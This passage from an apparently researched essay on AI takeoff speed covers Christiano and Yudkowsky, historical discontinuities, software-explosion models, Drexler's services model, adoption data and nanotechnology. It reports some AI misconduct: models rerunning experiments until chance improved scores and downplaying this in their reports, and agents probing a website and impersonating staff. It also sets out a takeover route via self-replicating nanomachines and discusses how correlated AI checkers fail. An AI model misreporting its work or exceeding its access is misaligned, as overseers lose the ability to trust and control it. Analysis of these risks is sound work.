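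Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one small question to bet on, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result slightly favors Yudkowsky, but it is evidence about how soon AI would become good at mathematics, and AI could have reached that level early through small steps.

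### How often technology jumps

If both sides can name inventions that support their view, it helps to count cases. The research group AI Impacts collected 37 trends in past technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record represented.

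*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress, measured at the earlier rate, in a single jump. They include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and the first nuclear weapons. Another five clearly brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of their trends, but those trends were too short or too noisy for the jumps to mean much.

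About a third of the trends had at least one of the large jumps, and trends averaged one such jump per thousand years. The fraction is probably lower for technology in general, since people had suggested many of these trends because they suspected a jump. The yearly rate is also a poor forecast for AI, because most of the jumps came after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better. The study does show that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had previously thought.

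The study's details support both sides. Trends in the features of particular products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the doubtful ones, while all other trends averaged 0.7. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money. These findings support Christiano, whose argument applies only to things that many people are trying to improve. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, were smooth, and no record came more than a few years ahead of the trend.

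The Atlantic flight supports Yudkowsky. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but they couldn't set the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so smooth progress in range produced a sudden drop in crossing times. Anyone who had followed aeroplanes could have seen it coming, though, and Grace makes the same point about missiles. People can use smooth trends to anticipate sudden changes if they follow the right trends and know where the threshold is.

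Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, that jump would have taken more than 5,000 years.

Grace lists several possible explanations for the jump. The bombs used a newly discovered source of energy. They needed a critical mass of material, so a bomb half the size would not have produced half the explosion. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion on it.

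The jump was much smaller by the measures that mattered militarily in 1945. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. American bombers had already killed people on a similar scale in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, using ordinary incendiaries. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years but did not gain control of the Soviet Union, so even a real discontinuity with a long lead did not produce a decisive strategic advantage. That was partly because bombs were scarce and could not copy themselves.

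One difference between AI and the atomic bomb supports Christiano's argument. The Manhattan Project could leap ahead partly because it multiplied spending on explosives research, which would be hard to do in AI, where spending is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year. AI could still advance suddenly if it crosses a threshold, or if people are slow to understand the importance of a discovery.

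### The same argument applied to assemblers

Christiano's argument resembles some of the objections to a sudden assembler breakthrough, but he did not take it from them. In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky discuss nanotechnology only as something that a very capable AI might build, and neither mentions Drexler or his critics. Alexander and Grace do not cite those disputes either. The link between the two debates is Hanson, who argued against self-sufficient factories before he argued against a local AI takeoff. Yudkowsky complained that *Takeoff Speeds* read like Hanson's side of the 2008 debate.

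The closest match is Yudkowsky's own 2008 account of machines that make more and more of their own parts, which is a small-scale version of Christiano's argument.

Christiano's argument would have worked less well for assemblers than for AI. A language model that makes mistakes already has customers, but a slightly worse assembler, though easier to build, may be worth almost nothing. The Ottawa researchers' carbon structures have no commercial use yet, and hardly anyone else is trying to build them. A machine that makes 90 per cent of its own parts would be valuable, so the last stage of development might be gradual. But the long early stage offers investors little return, and a field like that could stay small for decades and then change quickly.

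### Fast and continuous at once

A continuous takeoff can be fast, so AI's rapid improvement since the 2021 exchange does not by itself show that Yudkowsky was right. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but is still dangerously steep to ski down.

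The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI can do by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists the best results by year: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. The length grew by a factor of eight to ten each year from 2022 to 2025. Over the full period of about four years, it doubled more than ten times, following a fairly steady curve.

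When discontinuities are measured in years of progress, a trend this steep makes it hard for anything to count as a large one. If the length of tasks that models can handle grows ninefold in a year, a model ten years ahead of the trend would have to handle tasks more than three billion times as long as the last model could. A ninefold jump overnight would put a model only one year ahead. The absence of large discontinuities is therefore less reassuring in AI than in shipbuilding, because a jump small enough to pass as ordinary progress could still catch everybody unprepared.

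Test scores can also mislead in the other direction, by making progress look more sudden than it is. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when the test appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

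Steady improvement can also produce these figures. Suppose that the odds of solving a problem, the ratio of successes to failures, grow by the same factor every month. To get from 5 to 97.6 per cent in fourteen months, they must grow by about 60 per cent a month. The score would then be about 18 per cent after three months, 48 after six, 79 after nine and 94 after twelve. It rises fastest in the middle because so many of the problems are of similar difficulty, and it slows at the end because few unsolved problems are left. The real scores also passed through intermediate values. Epoch AI had reported records of 19 per cent and then, in January 2026, 31 per cent.

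Different companies' models have also stayed close together, separated by the small steps that Christiano expected. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives three models' scores on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests: 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra.

He was right about other things too. In 2021 he predicted that bad coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before anything more dramatic happened. They did, but revenue grew faster than he guessed. He thought it might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would have made it at most about $160 million by 2025. In December of that year, Anthropic announced that its coding assistant alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. He also predicted enormous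 investment, which has arrived. And the most capable systems have come from language models, where most of the money was, rather than from an unusual prototype at the edge of the field.

Christiano also predicted that competitors would force Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, to lower its very high prices. Nvidia's profit margins rose instead. His argument relies on money to keep anyone from getting far ahead, but Nvidia's success suggests that money does not always let competitors catch up quickly.

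The claim that a slightly worse AI has almost as large an effect is more doubtful. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about 65 per cent of the requirements. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the newer models released in November met the standard for an employee. Work that is two-thirds right can save time, but someone still has to find and fix the rest. Even if the models improve steadily, their value to an employer could rise quite abruptly once nobody needs to check their work. Christiano thought such jumps would be small, because by then people would be contributing only a little to the result.

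### Models of feedback

Human researchers have made most of this progress, with more and more help from AI. The dispute has always been about what happens when AI does most of the research.

Tom Davidson tried to model the path to that point in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years, with AI far beyond human ability within another year. He was quite unsure, giving about a 10 per cent chance to a takeoff of less than three months and about 20 per cent to one of more than ten years. A three-year takeoff could be continuous and still be too short for Christiano's four-year doubling, unless growth had sped up a good deal before the takeoff began.

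More recent work concentrates on software. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems find better ways to train and run AI, and progress speeds up without new chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson examined this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The outcome depends mostly on a number they call r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

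Suppose that AI does all the research, that the speed of research rises in proportion to the efficiency of the software, and that the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take the following times:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
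|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 510 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 20 months |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in 2008 about the same balance between researchers getting faster and problems getting harder. Nobody can measure r precisely, and a modest error in it makes the difference between a few years and a few decades. The value of r should also fall as software approaches the best the chips allow, so no explosion would go on forever.

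In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that such an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

These models are consistent with Christiano's argument about continuity, because every row of the table describes a smooth curve. They fit his forecast for output less well, because a thousandfold improvement in software over 20 months could happen inside a few companies' computers before factories and offices had changed much. They also make a small lead more valuable, as it would be with assemblers that copied themselves quickly.

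The most doubtful assumption is that research speeds up in proportion to improvements in the software. New training methods have to be tested on real chips, and doing a thousand times as much thinking doesn't make it possible to run a thousand times as many experiments. If experiments limit the pace of research, even a high r may produce only a modest acceleration.

### Can AI do the research yet?

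Epoch AI tested this directly in October 2026. Its researchers asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol seemed to have got its small gain by copying older methods. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and downplayed this in their reports. Two newer models' training data probably included the human method, but they still failed to match it. So the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

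*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected the results.

AI is much more useful when the goal is easy to measure. In a pilot experiment reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned models. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6, one generation older, reached in eight. They were therefore 1.8 times as fast. If such tasks made up half of all research time and the rest did not change, research as a whole would go about 1.3 times as fast.

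A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible shows a similar division. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* separates shallow improvements from deep ones, and classes Muon, a training method that humans devised in 2024, as deep. Muon cut the record time by 21 per cent. AI systems have helped with a few of the contest's recent records. On other tasks, they have beaten the best human programmers at speeding up particular calculations, mostly by carrying out known strategies better.

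This roughly matches Christiano's prediction that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, but it doesn't show how long the mediocre stage will last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Google DeepMind reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model has not yet reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimates a roughly 30 per cent chance that a threshold crossing will be reported by late 2027.

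Well-informed people draw very different conclusions from this evidence. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at only about 20 per cent. His median date for full automation was 2040.

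Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, because a computer can check a proof immediately, while a new training method needs expensive experiments. That is a reason to put less weight on the evidence that shifted Patel's view. But the people who ran Epoch AI's test think the models that failed it did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

The early date is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's definition. If AI matches every expert by 2030 and the first one-year doubling of world output starts in 2032, a four-year doubling has to begin by 2028 to meet it. Growth would have to average 19 per cent a year over those four years, up from about 3 per cent in 2026. Erdil's date leaves another decade for growth to pick up.

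## Distributed development and slow adoption of AI

How steadily AI improves is a separate question from who controls it and how soon people put it to use. One company could end up in control even after a smooth takeoff, and ordinary life could take years to change after a fast one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that AI would develop as many specialised services, with no single agent at the centre. In 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would take decades to spread through the economy, however quickly laboratories improve it.

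### An industry that improves itself

Drexler argued against the picture of AI that Yudkowsky had defended, in which one system rewrites itself until it outthinks everybody else. In his account, AI research consists of many tasks, such as devising training algorithms, writing tests and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. People now do most of these tasks, so if AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up these as well. Each improvement then helps researchers automate more of the work, creating feedback across the whole field without any system having to modify itself.

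This research would produce services. Drexler's main example was translation. A translation system might need a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but its task ends when it has turned one text into another. It doesn't need to be able to train new translation systems, because developers can keep that work separate. If one of the services is developing new services, the collection can in time do anything a general AI could. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services" and concluded that self-modifying general agents "offer no compelling value".

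Drexler thought automated research might become extremely fast, and he warned that familiar harms such as crime and economic disruption could arrive sooner than people expected. He was optimistic because he thought other people would have powerful AI too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the word "superpower" for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world, so at most one system can have a particular superpower at a time. Drexler contrasted this with a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by today's standards. An AI that could break into any computer built in 2019 would have a supercapability, but it would not have a superpower if defenders used equally good AI.

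Whether defenders would have equally good AI depends on how far ahead the leading project is. Drexler found it hard to imagine more AI ability inside one project than in the world outside it. But he conceded that steeply accelerating progress, if it came from proprietary tools, could open wide gaps between groups and concentrate the strongest abilities in a leader. His model doesn't rule out a monopoly, since one company could own a thousand narrow services.

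### What Drexler carried over from nanotechnology

Peter McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, compared the services model to Drexler's earlier move from self-copying assemblers to factories. No single machine in such a factory can copy itself, and similarly the services model takes the "self" out of self-improvement. Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), traced the services model to 1988, when Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed building software out of small modules that would have their own resources and property rights and provide services to one another.

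The argument for AI services descends from the earlier argument for factories in nanotechnology, and it has the same weakness. The move to factories answered the fear of grey goo, but one owner could still pull far ahead of everyone else. Splitting AI into services likewise reduces the danger from an agent with its own goals, but it does much less to stop the owner of the best services from outgrowing all its rivals.

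McCluskey also noticed that nanotechnology developers would clearly prefer factories to free-living replicators, because factories are safer and have few drawbacks, whereas AI developers might prefer a unified agent if it did the work better. In one of his examples, people want AI to cure cancer. An agent left to itself might choose a solution they would hate, such as freezing the patients, so Drexler wanted people to divide the project into narrower goals and check each one. McCluskey guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours to months. He thought most people would accept the delay, but he found the example "close enough to be unsettling". He was about 50 per cent confident that services and a normal degree of vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

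### Would one agent do the work better?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo summed up the main objection in *Comments on CAIS*: more powerful services are harder to make safe, and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many jobs are also hard to divide. Someone negotiating a contract has to keep in mind what the client wants, what the other side will accept and what a court would enforce. Three separate programs handling these would have to keep exchanging information.

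Another critic, Rohin Shah, pointed out that in vision and language, neural networks trained on a whole task had beaten systems assembled from separately designed parts. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks later.

Hanson replied that Marx and Engels had made a similar mistake about companies when they expected each industry to end up with one giant firm, and the giants to merge. A company can make or buy each thing it needs. Making it is better when the work needs close coordination with the company's main decisions, or when a useful contract would be hard to write. Otherwise, small firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought the critics were ignoring this history and the similar history of people who underestimated how hard it is to build large programs without internal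 structure.

Hanson distinguished Drexler's argument from his own. His case against a local takeoff was that innovations are rarely big enough to put one team far ahead, while Drexler argued that tasks rarely come in pieces so big that one system has to do them all. Hanson's argument could therefore hold even if Drexler's was wrong.

People specialise partly because they learn slowly, which weakens the comparison with companies. Few people have time to master both organic chemistry and accounting. In January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Drexler thought similar considerations would apply to machines, and he found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge.

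### One model, many jobs

*Reframing Superintelligence* led many readers to think that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, the report's great omission was foundation models, which are large general models that developers train once and then adapt to uses such as translation, programming and tutoring with instructions and a little extra training. Shah and Ngo were therefore more accurate about how developers would build AI. By 2023 Drexler had accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

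Drexler was closer to the truth about how people would use AI. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on two years of articles, he observes that systems with many components have become dominant, that coordinating them is now a central problem, and that most so-called agents carry out tasks somebody has assigned to them. He produced the essay this way himself, steering Claude, Anthropic's general model, as it picked out and summarised the core of the earlier articles, and editing the result. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with realising before ChatGPT that people's first contact with truly powerful AI would be with many interacting services.

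Drexler's safety argument fits the new systems less well. He wanted different AIs to propose plans, criticise them and monitor the work, and he called diversity among them essential to independent checks. But in a team of agents, the planner, the workers and the checker may all be copies of one model. If each checker misses one error in ten, two with unrelated weaknesses would together miss one in a hundred, but two with identical weaknesses would still miss one in ten. Agents also sometimes go beyond their assigned tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents taking part in another company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.

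Foundation models also make a monopoly easier to achieve. If every job needed its own model, a company would have to lead in thousands of separate models to dominate the economy. When one model can do most jobs, the company with the best model has a lead in nearly all of them. Such a model resembles the general plant in Hanson's nanotechnology scenarios, except that most users rent it from its maker and have nothing at home that would keep working if the maker cut them off. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, which is sympathetic to Drexler's work, lists very large models and economic concentration among the subjects Drexler says little about.

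### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected AI to matter a great deal, and by "normal" they meant that people would absorb it gradually and stay in control of it. Their argument depends on separating stages that people often conflate, since progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrated the stages with software. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Early adoption comes when individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and adaptation comes when people change their habits to take advantage of it, perhaps by having software made for each person.

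Safety concerns slow the later stages wherever mistakes can do serious harm. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples was a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to demand long trials.

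Organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it poses no danger. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, because the large gains came only after owners rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. A congressional committee made much the same argument about nanotechnology in 2007.

Slow adoption would make the effects of even a sudden invention gradual. Suppose a model appeared overnight that could raise any firm's output by half, and 5 per cent of firms adopted it each year. Total output would rise by about 2.5 per cent of its original level every year for twenty years. In a May 2025 newsletter post, Narayanan and Kapoor denied for this reason that AI would have sudden effects once it reached any particular level of ability.

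Many people took the essay to mean that AI was overrated. Interest in it surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed some users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the surge strange and suggested that anyone who accepted the thesis because of GPT-5 might not have understood it. The thesis is about the speed of adoption, so it should hold even if models become much better.

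In 2026 they turned to measuring one of the obstacles, the unreliability of AI agents. A paper they co-wrote, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. For example, two agents might each complete 80 per cent of a hundred tasks. One always succeeds at the same eighty, so its owner can learn which twenty to keep for people. The other has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at any task, so its owner has to check everything. Both get the same score on an ordinary test, but only the first saves much labour.

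### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A year after the essay appeared, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still presented whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) concedes a good deal to Narayanan and Kapoor, calling them "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it also objects that a technology whose effects are gradual at first is not necessarily continuous with earlier ones. This is correct, and the historical examples can't establish that continuity for AI, because electric motors never helped to design better electric motors.

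Slow adoption limits the customers of AI much more than its makers, and this is the more serious difficulty with the argument. A laboratory that uses its own models for research doesn't need a hospital's approval and can reorganise its work in a week. A government that wants AI for weapons or surveillance can also get around the usual delays. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research has its own limits, since experiments take time and some knowledge comes only from using a product. The recent failures of AI models at open-ended research give this answer some support for now. Still, their argument is much stronger on when AI will raise economic growth than on whether a laboratory could gain a decisive strategic advantage first.

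Drexler gives a different reason to expect faster change. He thinks AI will often remove bottlenecks that look fixed, by replacing whole processes and bypassing inflexible organisations. An insurance company that takes ten years to reorganise might lose its customers to a new one that has used AI from the start. This seems plausible in advertising or software, where anyone can open a business, but less so for hospitals and power grids, where a newcomer faces the same regulators as everyone else.

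The kind of nanotechnology that governments funded developed like an ordinary technology. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* reports its use in television screens, vaccines and computer chips, whose makers mostly stopped using the word "nano". This was the sort of slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But the products were separate materials and devices, each useful in a few industries. Nobody has built an assembler, so the history of nanotechnology can't show how quickly people would adopt a machine that does nearly everything.

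### How far adoption has got

By late 2026 a quarter of US businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share was above 60 per cent. The bureau's survey counts businesses that have used AI in the previous two weeks, and the overall figure gives large and small businesses equal weight.

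Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent used it daily. These figures are compatible with the Census Bureau's because Gallup counts employees rather than employers. In a town with nine five-person shops and one clinic that employs 55 people, if everyone at the clinic uses AI and nobody else does, only a tenth of employers use it but 55 per cent of employees do. Some people also use AI at work without telling their employer.

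The effect on profits is smaller still. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, even though a tiny effect would count. The share had not grown, but this could hide larger gains at companies that were already benefiting. If the 16 per cent of employees who use AI daily each saved a tenth of their time, and nobody else saved any, employers would save 1.6 per cent of all working hours, which suggests why most companies notice little.

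Narayanan and Kapoor's main prediction has therefore held up well so far. Models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but even in the United States, most firms still did not use them. The exception is the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such companies are also best placed to use AI to improve AI.

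### Who has the models

Slow adoption doesn't prevent concentration. A technology that most firms have barely started to use can already belong to a few companies.

The best evidence for wide sharing is how quickly other developers match a leading model. Some release their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. Larger open models, the best of which now come from China, are only months behind.

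A one-year lag matters more when progress is fast. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that the best models could handle grew about ninefold a year up to 2025. At that rate, if the leading model can manage a twelve-hour task, a model a year behind can manage one of about 80 minutes. Open models can therefore stay the same time behind the leader and still give their users far less capable AI. They do prevent anyone from monopolising last year's AI, but they also make it impossible to keep that AI away from criminals.

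Falling prices spread ability in a similar way. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Some prices fell much faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents within eighteen months, a rate of at least 80-fold a year. Estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates that range from about threefold a year on one set of mathematics problems to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

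Cheaper AI helps small businesses that could not afford it before. It also helps the owners of huge data centres, whose existing chips can now do many times as much work. Falling prices therefore let everyone do more with AI, but do not necessarily narrow the gap between rich and poor users.

### Who has the chips

Computing power is spread much less evenly than AI models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. A university with $100 million could pay for less than 0.3% of one. Nobody could train a leading AI model in a garage, where Regis thought somebody might conceivably build an assembler.

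Computing capacity is also unequal between countries. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Colossus 2 could therefore run roughly fourteen times as many copies of the same model. The comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't give the ratio between the two countries. Chinese developers have also built models close to the frontier despite their disadvantage. But stolen or published weights are less useful to a group with few chips to run them on.

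The supply of chips also limits how fast a leader could grow. Anyone with the file can copy a trained model quickly, but each copy needs hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, a company would gain only about 13 per cent from a month's head start. The production systems that Drexler described in *Nanosystems*, which could double in about three hours, would have turned the same month into an overwhelming advantage. The chip supply slows a leader down but doesn't stop it, because better software could let it get more from the chips it already had.

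AI companies have become somewhat less dependent on a single chip designer, Nvidia, because Google's TPU chips offer an alternative. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s. However, only very rich companies can buy either kind of chip in such quantities.

Comparisons between released models can also understate a laboratory's lead, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that the construction on which the disproof depends has a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Companies sometimes share such models with chosen partners.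 The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that a startup used an Anthropic model unavailable to the public to prove a well-known conjecture about quantum computing.

If the length of tasks AI can complete grows ninefold a year, a company that keeps a model private for six months can use AI that handles tasks three times as long as its products can. When several companies do this, they all pull ahead of everyone else, even if none pulls ahead of the others. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether one company had gone further than the rest.

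## Whether advanced AI would bring the assembler breakthrough after all

An AI needs chips and electricity, so it would soon stop working if it got rid of the people who run the chip factories and power stations. With an assembler, it could make chips, generators and more assemblers without anyone's help. It would then have the self-sufficiency that Hanson doubted any small group could achieve.

The disputes about assemblers and takeoff therefore both raise the question of how long a very capable AI would take to develop molecular machinery. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to have technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Others conclude from the history of nanotechnology that the physical world will change much more slowly than software. Epoch AI points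 out that many people have studied how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how long an AI of a given ability would need to develop a particular technology.

### Yudkowsky's claim

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought people would probably develop assemblers gradually, but that a clever enough AI could start from proteins ordered by mail. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* used a similar route to illustrate the least that a superintelligent AI could do. The AI designs proteins that form simple molecular machinery, which builds better machinery, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", his name for tiny replicators that live on sunlight and air. The route is close to the one in *Engines of Creation*, except that an AI does the designing.

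Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their reasons in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are already solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, and trees build wood largely out of carbon from the air. Evolution produced both under two severe constraints. It can only keep changes that help immediately, so it cannot easily produce a device that is useless until every part is in place. It also builds mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes depend on forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. Engineers face neither constraint, so Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what is possible.

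This is a good argument that something better than algae can exist, but it is less informative about what that would be. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) makes this point using the example of birds, which proved that heavy things could fly but were a poor model for aeroplanes. Machines that flap their wings exist, but they are much less capable than aeroplanes.

The claim about speed rests on two further premises. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person on existing hardware, which would give it about 27 years of thought a day. They also guess that developing nanotechnology mostly requires thinking, and that the testing need not take long. With that much thought available, the speed of development would depend almost entirely on how long the testing takes.

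### titotal's investigation

A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) reports in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" does not appear in the scientific literature, and that its earliest use online seems to be a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. The nearest real research was Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration, which had planned to achieve working mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and mass assembly before 2023, and to have factories on sale by 2030.

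Most of the collaboration's work was theoretical. In one paper that titotal discusses, a tool tipped with germanium carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. Bonding the pair to the surface releases about 3 electronvolts, so that step is easy. Pulling the tool away takes about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply. But the pair may come away with the tool, and according to the calculation that outcome has the lower energy. According to the paper, two tools would also fuse if their tips met, and a tip that touched the side of another tool would pick up hydrogen and become useless. A factory would therefore have to keep a vast number of tools from ever touching.

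Titotal found it hard to believe the later simulation in which the germanium tool always succeeded. The Ottawa experiments, in which a different germanium tool usually worked on silicon, have since given some reason to be less sceptical.

The collaboration's experiments went worse. Moriarty told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Microscope tips lose their atomic structure in use. On silicon, an experimenter can often restore a tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. This problem stopped the diamond project, and no amount of work on the best tool for placing carbon would have revealed it.

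Based on this record, titotal guessed that factories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. AI would speed up some calculations and laboratory tasks, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why experiments failed. titotal also noted that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest.

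The phrase "at the current rate" is the weak point. In 2023 titotal considered the research "fairly dead", with hardly any mention of it after 2013, but by then the Ottawa project had been running for about four years. The rate of progress in such a small field is weak evidence of what a large effort by people or AIs could do.

### The replies

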